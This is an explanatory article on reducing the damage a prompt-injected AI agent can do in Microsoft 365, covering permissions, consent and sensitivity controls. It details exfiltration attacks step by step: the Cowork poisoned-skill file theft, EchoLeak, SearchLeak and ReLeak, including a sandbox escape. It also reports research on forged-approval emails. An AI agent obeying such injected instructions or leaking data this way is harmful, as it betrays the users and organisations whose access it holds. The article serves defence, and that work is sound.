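# Limiting the damage a hijacked AI agent can do in Microsoft 365 and similar office suites: permissions, download blocking and sensitivity labels

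## What does an AI agent inherit when it works under a person's account?

Microsoft 365 is a suite of office programs that organisations rent as a cloud service. It includes Outlook for mail and calendars, Teams for chat and meetings, SharePoint for sites with shared files, and OneDrive for each employee's own files. Each organisation has its own separate space in the service, called a tenant. Microsoft also sells an AI assistant for the suite, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and with it an AI agent, Copilot Cowork. An employee describes a job to Cowork in ordinary language, and Cowork breaks it into steps and carries them out, using AI models from Anthropic. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone*, reported Cowork's general release on 16 June 2026.

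To do any of this, Cowork needs access to mail, files and calendars, so Microsoft gives it the employee's own. According to Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations*, Cowork "acts as you", which means it uses the employee's sign-in and can't see any file the employee can't see. An AI system that works under a user's identity and with that user's access rights is an agent with delegated authority. This arrangement limits what the agent can reach, but many employees have very broad access.

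### One request, from sign-in to answer

Suppose an employee, Priya, signs in through Microsoft Entra ID, the service that holds the organisation's accounts, and then types "summarise my week" to an AI agent. The agent's software asks Microsoft's identity platform for an access token, a digital pass that it must attach to each request for data. The token contains claims, which Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics* describes as details about the application and, when the application acts for somebody, about that person. In Microsoft's scheme for agents, this kind of token identifies Priya as the user and the agent as the party acting for her. If the agent needs several services, it exchanges the first token for others, again on her behalf.

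Cowork then plans its steps. Priya doesn't need to point it to particular files. Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* says that Cowork draws on Work IQ, a layer that connects her emails, meetings, files, chats and calendar with signals such as who she works with.

The agent fetches the material by calling Microsoft Graph, the programming interface through which apps and agents reach mail, files, chats and directory data. One call might request this week's calendar entries, and another a document that Priya edited on Tuesday. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* describes two checks that each call must pass. The application's token must list the permission that the call requires, and Priya herself must have the right to read the item. For a SharePoint file, she must be one of its owners or readers. If either check fails, the agent gets an error code instead of the item.

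The retrieved files and messages go into the prompt, the text the model works from. Microsoft calls this step grounding. The model then writes the summary, or it selects another step and the cycle repeats.

### Delegated and application permissions

Priya's request used delegated permissions, which let an app act for a signed-in user but never beyond that user's own rights. Application permissions let an app act under its own identity with no user signed in, often across the whole tenant. The same permission name can give very different access depending on the type. In Microsoft's example, Files.Read.All covers only the files the user can already open when it is a delegated permission, but every file in the organisation when it is an application permission. Users can often consent to delegated permissions for their own data, whereas only senior administrators can approve application permissions.

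Under delegated access, an agent can do only what both the app's permissions and the user's own permissions allow. Microsoft (2018) called this a "logical intersection" in its guidance to developers. The limit covers actions as well as files, so an agent with permission to read a document but not to edit it can't edit it, even if Priya can.

In an invented example, Priya's tenant holds 500,000 files. She has permission to open 40,000 of them: her own, her team's, and many on sites that somebody once shared with the whole company. Her weekly summary needs about 60.

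| The agent's permission | Files the permission covers | Files Priya may open | Files the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated, all files | 500,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Delegated, a few selected sites | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 (the overlap) |
| Delegated, all files, after a clean-up of Priya's access | 500,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Application, all files | 500,000 | no user involved | 500,000 |

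In the first row, 39,940 of the 40,000 files the agent can reach (99.85 per cent) have nothing to do with the request. The rule does not reduce this surplus, because access depends only on what the app and Priya are each allowed to do, not on which 60 files she needs for the task.

Priya could already open those 40,000 files before any agent arrived, but in practice she would never have looked at most of them. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says that designers of permission systems counted on friction to deter curious people, and that agents don't get frustrated or tired. Zenity sells products for policing agents, so Bargury has an interest in the worry, but the point doesn't depend on his word. A search that would take a person days takes an agent very little time, so software can now make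 full use of access rights that nobody used before.

### How a stranger's text can borrow the employee's rights

So far the agent has done what Priya asked. But almost anyone can email her, and one of the messages the agent reads for her summary is from a supplier. Suppose that message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to collect documents about pricing and send them to an outside address.

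This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads make it act for an attacker instead of its user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the attack as involving a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The supplier is entitled to decide what its email says, but not what Priya's agent does next. The attack succeeds when the model treats text in the email as instructions it should follow. Cowork users can also set up tasks that run when an email arrives, so an outsider's message may start the agent as well as steer it.

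In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't reliably keep instructions separate from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent this by writing queries so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and instructions and data are both text. For example, a candidate could hide a sentence in a CV that tells a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. Filters and special training make such attacks harder, but David C doubts that they will ever stop them completely, so he advises designers to reduce the impact of the attacks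 that get through.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes two further difficulties. First, if a safeguard correctly refuses 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the 1 per cent of cases where it fails. Second, users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. An agent summarising one entry in a software project's issue list may find that the entry depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. A blanket ban on acting on what it reads would make the agent much less useful.

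*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build agents with substantial resistance to prompt injection. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. This restricts the agent to certain kinds of task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reliable guarantees are unlikely for general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model. Cowork is a general-purpose agent. Microsoft filters its inputs and tests it against injected instructions, but an organisation that adopts it should still plan for when an injection works.

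Security engineers call the general pattern the confused deputy problem, in which somebody tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and no way to keep them apart.

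An agent with more rights than its user can reveal data the user isn't allowed to see. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), someone without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has it to list all salaries. Delegated permissions prevent this because the agent can open only what both it and the user are allowed to open.

These checks don't prevent an attack through the injected email. The outsider who wrote it has no rights, but the agent misuses Priya's authority. The token is genuine, the app has its permission, and Priya may open the file, so both checks pass. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the situation this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The practical consequence, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), is that the severity of an injection scales with the authority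 available at that moment.

### Least privilege

If an agent's access determines how much damage it can do, the obvious remedy is to give it less access. Computer scientists have called this the principle of least privilege since the 1970s. It holds that a program, like a person, should have only the access its job requires. This limits the damage from errors and attacks but doesn't prevent them.

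The principle is fairly easy to apply to ordinary software. Microsoft tells developers to look for unused and reducible permissions. If an app only lists files but also has permission to read calendars, the calendar permission is unused and the app's owner should remove it. If an app only displays user profiles but has permission to edit them, that permission is reducible and the owner should replace it with the read-only version.

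Agents make this harder because their job changes with each request. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, the developer of a phone app knows in advance what the app is for and can list its permissions accordingly. Nobody can write that list for an agent before hearing the task. Priya's summary requires permission to read but not to send, yet she may then ask the same agent to email the summary to her manager. An organisation that sets permissions once for all tasks has to allow for both requests, so the agent can send mail even when it only needs to write the summary.

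### Three dimensions of blast radius

Blast radius means everything an attacker could read, change or send by controlling one agent or account. Reading, changing and sending are worth assessing separately because a security measure may limit one without affecting the others.

Cowork can search Priya's mail, chats, calendar and files, along with any shared sites she can open. According to Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, the agent can't reach files stored on her own device or read encrypted or rights-protected files.

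An agent that can change things can do damage even if no information leaves the organisation. Cowork can edit documents, move files between folders, delete emails and decline meetings, although according to the same card it can't delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint. It can also act outside Microsoft's own programs. *Copilot Cowork Governance* (Heil, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft announced the general availability of write actions through connectors, which link Copilot to other companies' software. Copilot can now create, update and delete data in that software if the other company allows it.

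An attacker gains little from an agent that can read a confidential file but has no way to pass it on. Copilot Cowork can send email, post in Teams and invite people to meetings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues for removing such abilities: "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." Data can also leave by other routes, as the file theft from Cowork in the next section illustrates.

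Before Cowork sends, posts, schedules or modifies something, it shows Priya a preview and waits for her approval. Microsoft's *Application card* calls this the primary safety mechanism. She can choose not to be asked again about that type of action for the rest of the conversation. Approval is a real obstacle for an attacker only if Priya reads the previews, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Approval also does little for the first dimension, because the card does not list searching or reading among the actions that need it.

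### Restricting the employee, or only the agent

An organisation can limit the damage a hijacked agent can do in two ways. It can reduce Priya's permissions, which also reduces the agent's, or it can restrict only the agent and leave Priya's access unchanged.

The clean-up in the table above took the first route and cut the agent's reach to 10,000 files. This protects the other 30,000 from any agent Priya might use and from a thief who steals her password, but she loses access to them too and may turn out to need some. Limiting the agent to selected sites took the second route and cut its reach further, to 2,000 files. Priya lost only the agent's help with the rest, but a thief with her password, or a second agent without the same limit, could still reach all 40,000.

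The main controls divide roughly along this line:

- **Microsoft Graph permissions** determine which data and actions an agent may request. They restrict only the agent.
- **Access clean-up** removes oversharing, meaning files or sites open to more people than their owners intended or the work requires. It restricts employee and agent together.
- **Restricted Access Control** is a SharePoint setting that admits only members of named groups to a site, whatever sharing links exist. It also restricts both.
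- **Restricted Content Discovery** hides a SharePoint site's content from Copilot and tenant-wide search without changing who may open it, so its main target is the agent.
- **The block download policy** lets people use files only in the browser, without downloading, printing or syncing. It restricts the employee directly, and its effect on an agent depends on how the agent fetches files.
- **Sensitivity labels** attach a classification to a file, email or site and can trigger encryption. An encrypted file can carry the right to open it (VIEW) without the right to copy content out of it (EXTRACT), which allows an organisation to treat a reader and an agent differently.
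- **Data loss prevention** rules detect sensitive or labelled content and block certain uses of it. A rule aimed at Copilot restricts only the agent.
- **Connector restrictions** limit the integrations through which outside AI products read Microsoft 365 content for a user. They leave the user's own access alone.

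## What can an attacker take through a hijacked agent?

In May 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated how an outsider could use Copilot Cowork to steal files containing financial and personal data. The victim in the demonstration asked Cowork to review the week's work, much as Priya did, and then opened Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the steps between that request and the theft.

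### How the Cowork theft worked

The attack began with a skill, a file of instructions for Cowork on how to do a particular kind of job. Employees often find these files online. Cowork loads them automatically from a folder in the employee's OneDrive, so administrators have little oversight of what their staff install. Five of the 81 lines in PromptArmor's skill file contained the injection, and they looked no longer than the others.

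When the victim asked for the weekly review, Cowork loaded the skill and followed the hidden lines, which described a supposed service for adding document previews. To use it, Cowork searched for recently edited files and obtained a pre-authenticated download link for each one. Until such a link expires, which happens soon, anyone who opens it can download the file without signing in. Cowork then wrote a Teams message containing images from the attacker's site, with the download links in the images' addresses.

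Cowork usually asks for approval before sending a message, but PromptArmor found that it immediately sends any message addressed to the employee using it, and the employee has no setting to change this. When the employee opened the message, Teams tried to load its images, which sent their full addresses, including the download links, to the attacker's server. The attacker could then open the links and take the files. Cowork's record of the task never showed the malicious part of the message, even if the employee clicked on it.

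The exception for messages to oneself became dangerous only because Teams contacts outside servers when it displays images, so such a message can reveal data to others. PromptArmor therefore treats the theft as a risk of the design rather than a single bug, and says it published the attack to warn users. It also reported to Microsoft a separate vulnerability that let data leave directly from the closed environment in which Cowork runs. Software developer Willison (2026), commenting on the demonstration in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, calls preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents.

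It is unclear whether Cowork still makes this exception. Microsoft's documentation can't confirm that it has ended, because it already listed approval as required in May, when Cowork was sending these messages without it. An administrator can test this by asking Cowork to send a harmless message to the administrator's own account and checking whether a preview appears first.

PromptArmor reports that the attack succeeded in all five trials. It first ran the attack with Cowork's model selection on automatic, which switches between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two, and the same injection worked. Opus 4.7 also searched more thoroughly for material for the weekly review, so it leaked more. Besides the files that Cowork had found on the automatic setting, it leaked every document from the victim's other Cowork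 sessions that week.

Five trials are very few, since an attack that worked only 55 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty. PromptArmor also sells monitoring of AI products, so it gains from alarming results. Using a skill file probably helped the attack, because Cowork is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill but has no such reason to obey a supplier's email. PromptArmor states that the attack doesn't depend on the source of the injection and could also come through web pages or connected software, but its published demonstration used a skill. The demonstration is good evidence that data could leave by this route, but weaker evidence about how often an injected email would get that far.

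Cowork's scheduled tasks make the problem worse because an employee can set a prompt, such as a weekly review, to run repeatedly. The poisoned skill would then run every week with nobody watching, and each run could collect links to that week's new files.

### Where a control could break the chain

The attacker needed every step to work, so an organisation has several places to intervene.

| Step in the theft | Kind of control that could break it |
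|---|---|
| The employee installs a poisoned skill | Review of skills before Cowork loads them |
| Cowork follows the hidden instructions | Injection filters and models trained to resist, which lower the odds |
| Cowork searches for files | Access clean-up, site restrictions and sensitivity labels, which leave less to find |
| Cowork obtains download links | The block download policy |
| Cowork sends the message | Approval for every message, including those to the employee's own account |
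| Teams loads images from the attacker's site | A block on images from unknown sites |
| The attacker opens the links | Encryption of the files, if the attacker has no right to decrypt them |

Only Microsoft can remove the approval exception, but the organisation can limit what Cowork finds and whether it can obtain download links. PromptArmor considers cutting excessive permissions the main way to limit the damage, and also suggests blocking downloads from particular SharePoint sites or of files with particular labels.

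Blocking the links would not have stopped Cowork from reading the files, though. An image address can carry stolen text as easily as a link can, and researchers have demonstrated this repeatedly with Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls a system a "lethal trifecta" if it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three in each of the following attacks. The researchers mostly had to find a new way to send data out, because Microsoft had tried to block the obvious ones.

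EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, required only that the victim receive an email and later ask Copilot an ordinary question. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Security wrote the email. They addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's injection filter let it through. They also made the email long and covered many workplace topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Copilot then followed the instructions, selected the most sensitive information it had retrieved and put it in the address of an image.

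The victim's browser would normally have blocked that image, because Microsoft had restricted Copilot's web page to images from approved sites. But the approved sites included a Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser contacted that service, which then requested the image from the attacker's server and sent the stolen text with that request.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Varonis built a link that could steal the title of an email after one click. The link led to Microsoft's genuine Copilot search page, so phishing filters had no reason to block it. Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email in an image address. This isn't strictly indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrived in the link and not in content that Copilot read.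 Microsoft had a safeguard that made such images harmless, but it took effect only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser loaded the image while Copilot was still writing, and Bing's image search fetched it. Email titles often contain login codes, which a thief can use to take over other accounts.

On 3 December 2026, the network security company Cato Networks published three further attacks under the name ReLeak, in a post of the same title (Simonovich, 2026). Cato had bought Aim Security the year before, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team was responsible for EchoLeak. As in EchoLeak, the victim received an email and later asked Copilot a normal work question.

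One of the ReLeak attacks again sent data through an image and Bing. Another had Copilot save a document with a link whose address contained confidential information. Tamilselvan (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* that something in Microsoft's systems followed the link between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the document. Cato's researchers saw this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and think an automatic link check caused it. In the remaining attack, Copilot ran code in an environment that Microsoft describes as cut off from the network, but the code got round the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server.

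| Attack | Data within reach | Way out | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Copilot's chat history and whatever it had fetched from mail, files, sites and Teams | Image address, passed on by Teams | Yes, as Willison reported |
| Cowork theft, May 2026 | Files the employee could open | Download links in the image addresses of a Teams message | Unclear for the approval exception |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive content the victim could open | Image address, passed on by Bing | Yes, according to Taler |
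| ReLeak, December 2026 | Whatever Copilot could retrieve with the victim's permissions | Image address passed on by Bing, link in a generated file, or code | Yes, in September and November 2026, according to Faisal |

Cato's researchers carried out the ReLeak attacks themselves as a demonstration, reported them to Microsoft and know of no customers who suffered one. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) wrongly suggests that criminals were at work, calling ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". EchoLeak also has no known victims. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft had found no evidence of anyone exploiting it.

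According to Faisal, Cato sent its reports to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the Bing route on 15 November, at least 87 days after learning of it. Customers could not patch the fault themselves, because it was on Microsoft's servers.

Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. But Copilot could leak only what it could retrieve, and Tamilselvan points out that restrictive permissions can narrow that. An organisation that had already removed access its employees didn't need would have lost less through every one of these routes, including those that nobody had found yet.

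### Can a model learn to refuse?

All these attacks relied on the model following a stranger's instructions. If models always refused, the ways out would matter much less.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that an agent can't refuse every attack without also refusing some legitimate requests. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if she has, but otherwise the email is an attack, and it may contain a false claim without any suspicious command to detect.

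The proof compares a situation where the action is appropriate with one where an attacker has produced exactly the same evidence. Since the agent can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

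Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof applies only where such indistinguishable pairs exist, and doesn't show that they always do. An agent that can verify the sender's identity, look up the approval or ask its user may be able to tell the two situations apart. But each of these checks covers only some of the claims an attacker might invent, and asking the user about everything would defeat the purpose of an agent.

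They also tested how easily an attacker could exploit this ambiguity. An email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the Cowork demonstration, had a tool for sending email, but its user had authorised it only to read. In 150 scenarios, another AI model wrote emails intended to make the assistant send something anyway. It made up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs per scenario, learning from its failures. It succeeded in 96.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.67 per cent for unoptimised emails. Its most common method was forging an earlier message from the user that gave permission. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, with success rates ranging from 63.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 92.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

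The test conditions favoured the attacker. The attacking model could see the assistant's standing instructions, which a real outsider might not know. The researchers also counted any unauthorised email as a success, even a harmless acknowledgement, whereas the Cowork attack required the agent to find files, obtain links and build a message. Still, the attacker's first email worked 61.4 per cent of the time, so most of the successes didn't depend on repeated attempts.

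Anthropic's tests of its newer models are more encouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time in coding tasks against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09 per cent against the older Opus 4.8. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in November, so resistance may have improved again.

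Low attack success rates in coding don't necessarily carry over to other work. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate reached 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. An office agent that reads mail and files doesn't quite match either setting, so these results aren't a reliable guide to Cowork.

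The kind of attack also matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In every scenario the harmful action was clearly against the user's wishes, such as hiding an email about a contract deadline. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker instead made the action look as if the user had approved it. A model could become very good at refusing obviously harmful actions and still carry out one that the user appears to have approved. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, and concludes that they establish "partial risk reduction, not a general solution".

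### Why limit the damage as well?

Lowering each attack's chance of success is worthwhile, but an attacker can easily try many times. Suppose somebody sends an organisation 1,000 malicious emails, each with a 0.41 per cent chance of hijacking an agent, which is Fable 5's rate in coding. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9959¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. The attacker could expect about 4 successes, compared with 21 against Opus 4.8. That is a large improvement, but what each hijacked agent can reach still matters.

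In the earlier example, limiting Priya's agent to selected sites cut the number of files a hijacked agent could expose twentyfold, from 40,000 to 2,000. The better model cut the number of hijacked agents about fivefold. The two reductions multiply, so together they cut the expected number of exposed files by a factor of about 100. This calculation is rough, because files differ in value and a thief may need only one, but it shows why an organisation with a very resistant model still has reason to restrict the agent's access.

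Restrictions inconvenience employees every day, while all four attacks described here were demonstrations with no known victims. That is a reason to begin with the most sensitive files. But the lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because Aim's researchers showed that EchoLeak could take data without any visible sign to the user or the administrators, so a customer would have had trouble noticing a theft. Microsoft can search its own records, so its statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than a customer's silence.

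Restrictions can also fail, as Microsoft's data loss prevention rules for Copilot did in February 2026. Even when they work, they can't protect the material the agent needs for its task. If an organisation blocked the agent's access to everything except the 60 or so files for Priya's weekly summary, a hijacked agent could still leak those files. They would be protected only if the model didn't follow the injected instructions or the organisation blocked the agent from sending the data out.

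## How far can an agent's own permissions be narrowed?

An organisation that builds its own agent can limit it to one site, one folder or even one file, but it can't limit Copilot Cowork this way. Microsoft decides what data Cowork may request, and customers decide only who gets Cowork and which extras they allow.

### A request for one file

Suppose Priya asks an agent to summarise a price list in her OneDrive. The agent sends Microsoft Graph this request, with its access token attached:

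`GET /me/drive/items/{item-id}/content`

Here "me" stands for the signed-in user, and the agent replaces "{item-id}" with the file's identifier. The agent needs only one of the permissions that allow this request. According to Microsoft, the narrowest ordinary delegated one is Files.Read. Broader ones also work, including Files.Read.All, Sites.Read.All and versions that also allow editing, such as Files.ReadWrite.

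Graph responds to a download request with a redirect to a pre-authenticated download link, the kind that Cowork leaked in PromptArmor's demonstration. Many programs follow the redirect automatically and download the file. Narrower permissions reduce the number of files an agent can get such links for, but it can still get them for the remaining files.

For an agent that works under its own identity, the narrowest ordinary permission for this request is Files.Read.All. The agent would need access to all 500,000 files in the tenant to read one price list. To avoid this, Microsoft introduced a separate group of permissions whose names end in "Selected".

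### What a hijacked agent could read

As a delegated permission, Files.Read lets an agent read the user's own files, while Files.Read.All lets it read every file the user can open. Microsoft describes Sites.Read.All as access to documents and list items on all sites on behalf of the signed-in user. A SharePoint list is a table of entries, such as a register of contracts or complaints, and can be as sensitive as any document.

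To compare these permissions, suppose that 3,000 of the 40,000 files Priya may open are in her own OneDrive. Suppose an administrator could also limit the agent to a few sites or to a single folder. The sites together hold 5,000 files, of which she may open 2,000, and the folder holds 200, all of which she may open.

| Permission | Hijacked agent acting for Priya could read | Hijacked agent with its own identity could read |
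|---|---|---|
| Files.Read | Her own 3,000 files | Not available |
| Files.Read.All | 40,000 files | 500,000 files |
| Sites.Read.All | 40,000 files, plus the lists she may open | 500,000 files, plus all lists |
| Sites.Selected, for a few sites | 2,000 files | 5,000 files |
| Files.SelectedOperations.Selected, for one folder | 200 files | 200 files |

Replacing Files.Read.All with access to a single folder cuts the delegated agent's reach by a factor of 200. But the 60 files Priya's weekly summary needs probably come from several sites, and next week she will need different ones. Selected permissions therefore suit an agent with a fixed job, such as answering questions about one product manual, much better than they suit a general assistant.

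File permissions also do not limit what an agent can do outside files. An agent with Mail.Read can read Priya's mailbox, and one with Mail.Send can send email as her. Withholding Mail.Send stops an agent from sending email through Graph, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the victim's browser sent the data out by loading an image.

### How Selected permissions work

When an administrator approves Files.Read.All, an app can start using it immediately. Approving a Selected permission gives the app no access at first. Microsoft requires three steps, shown here for an agent that should read only the pricing team's site:

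1. An administrator approves Sites.Selected for the agent.
2. Somebody with sufficient rights gives the agent a role on the pricing site. The role can be read, write, owner or full control.
3. The agent obtains a token that lists Sites.Selected and attaches it to its requests.

If any step is missing, the agent can't open the site. An administrator can remove the agent's access to the pricing site alone by deleting the role, or to every selected site by withdrawing approval of Sites.Selected. Similar permissions exist for individual lists, list items, folders and files.

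According to michev.info's *Granular permissions for working with files list items and lists*, a role on a site covers everything in the site and in any sites beneath it. An agent limited to a pricing site can therefore also read a salary spreadsheet that somebody once saved there. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) describes the same effect for folders, where access includes all the files inside.

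An older, broader permission can also undo the limit. SharePoint accepts any permission listed in the token, so an agent that holds both Sites.Selected and Sites.Read.All can still read every site. An administrator who adds the narrow permission also has to remove the broad one.

Narrower limits take more work. Assigning roles on whole sites requires Sites.FullControl.All, an extremely powerful permission. Each role on a list, folder or file also stops that item from inheriting the site's permissions, and SharePoint limits how many such exceptions an organisation can create. For most agents, a dedicated site containing only the material they need is easier to manage than hundreds of roles on individual files.

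Microsoft has made similar changes to its own software. In *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access*, Kannan, one of Microsoft's deputy security chiefs, reports that more than 200 engineers worked on removing excessive access in over 1,000 cases where the company's apps exchange data. For instance, an app that reads particular SharePoint sites now gets Sites.Selected instead of Sites.Read.All. Kannan is mainly concerned with apps that could open customers' content without proving that a user was involved, so the project doesn't imply that Cowork, which uses the employee's sign-in, can see less than the employee.

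### Who approves an agent's permissions

An outside agent can access an organisation's data only after a user consents for their own data or an administrator consents for everyone. The delegated form of Sites.Read.All doesn't require administrator consent according to Microsoft's list of permissions, but each tenant's consent policy can be stricter.

Microsoft has tightened its default app consent policy in stages. In 2025 it stopped employees from approving third-party apps that read the files and sites those employees can open. It then extended the block to mail, calendars and Teams content, which *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* scheduled for completion by late November 2025. In 2026 Microsoft added eight more permissions to the block, covering contacts, tasks and information about colleagues. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy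 will block 8 additional permissions* gives July 2026 as the expected completion date.

New tenants start with this policy, under the setting "Let Microsoft manage your consent settings". It doesn't apply to organisations that have set their own, so a company that chose looser rules years ago may still have them. Microsoft also lets employees approve mail access for several programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird.

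The default policy still lets an employee allow an outside agent to read their own OneDrive files and send email as them, because neither Files.Read nor Mail.Send is among Microsoft's published exceptions or the eight additions. Somebody who hijacked that agent could steal those files by emailing them out. An organisation can close this gap with a custom policy that requires an administrator's approval for these permissions too.

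More people can now give that approval. Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* announced that from March 2026 holders of the AI Administrator role could consent to most permissions for apps and agents across the tenant. Organisations previously needed a Global Administrator, the most powerful role, for some routine work with agents. The change removes a bottleneck, but it also lets more people expose the whole organisation to a badly chosen agent.

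Consent applies to the app and is given before anyone knows what the app will read. Once Priya's company has approved an agent, an attacker can use the agent's permissions through an email containing malicious instructions, without triggering another consent screen.

### Whose rights the agent uses

The figures for Priya's agent are based on it using her rights. But an agent may use the rights of the person who built it, or rights of its own, and then restricting Priya's rights does little to restrict the agent.

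An agent that uses the current user's permissions can't reveal more than that user is allowed to see, but it can reach more data when the user has broader access. The same agent might reach 2,000 files for a new employee and 200,000 for a senior executive.

Agents that use their creator's rights are a particular risk in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security company BeyondTrust explains in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that when a creator connects an agent to a tool, Copilot Studio uses the creator's credentials by default. Suppose a finance director builds an agent that answers questions about invoices, connects it to her files and publishes it in Teams. When a trainee asks it a question, the system checks the director's permissions rather than the trainee's.

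This weakens the organisation's defences in two ways. The trainee may be able to extract information that only the director should see. An outsider who hides instructions in an invoice can also reach the director's files, even if only the trainee uses the agent. Removing the trainee's access wouldn't help in either case.

Maxwell-Stewart recommends replacing the creator's credentials with an identity that has only the rights the agent needs. He also advises restricting which connectors an agent may combine, so that one agent can't both read internal files and write to an outside service. These protections are optional, and he thinks most organisations haven't turned them on. He gives no figures, and BeyondTrust sells products for controlling privileged access. An administrator can find out whether a particular agent still uses its creator's credentials by checking which account each of its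 connections uses.

An agent with its own identity isn't limited by any user's rights, so Microsoft considers it riskier in general. But an agent's permissions matter more than whether it has its own identity or acts for a user. In the table above, an agent with its own identity and access to one folder could expose 200 files, while an agent acting for Priya with Files.Read.All could expose 40,000. The folder agent would answer every user from the same 200 files, so its owner has to make sure that all its users are allowed to see them.

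Security rules aimed at agents may apply to only some of these arrangements. Conditional Access is Microsoft's system for allowing or refusing access based on factors such as the device or the level of risk. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, Conditional Access policies that target agent identities don't apply when an agent acts for a signed-in user. The user's own policies apply instead. An administrator who blocks risky agents may therefore wrongly assume that the rule covers an agent working for Priya.

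### What customers can change in Cowork

Microsoft offers administrators several controls over Cowork, but its guide lists none that reduces Cowork's Graph permissions. An organisation can't give Cowork the Sites.Selected permission and name the sites it may read. To limit what Cowork can read, the organisation has to restrict the content itself or the employee's access.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT support and other internal services, lets customers restrict which of a user's roles an agent may use. Without this restriction, the agent inherits all of them, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*. With it, a manager who can both read support tickets and approve purchases could have an agent that can only read tickets. Cowork has no documented equivalent.

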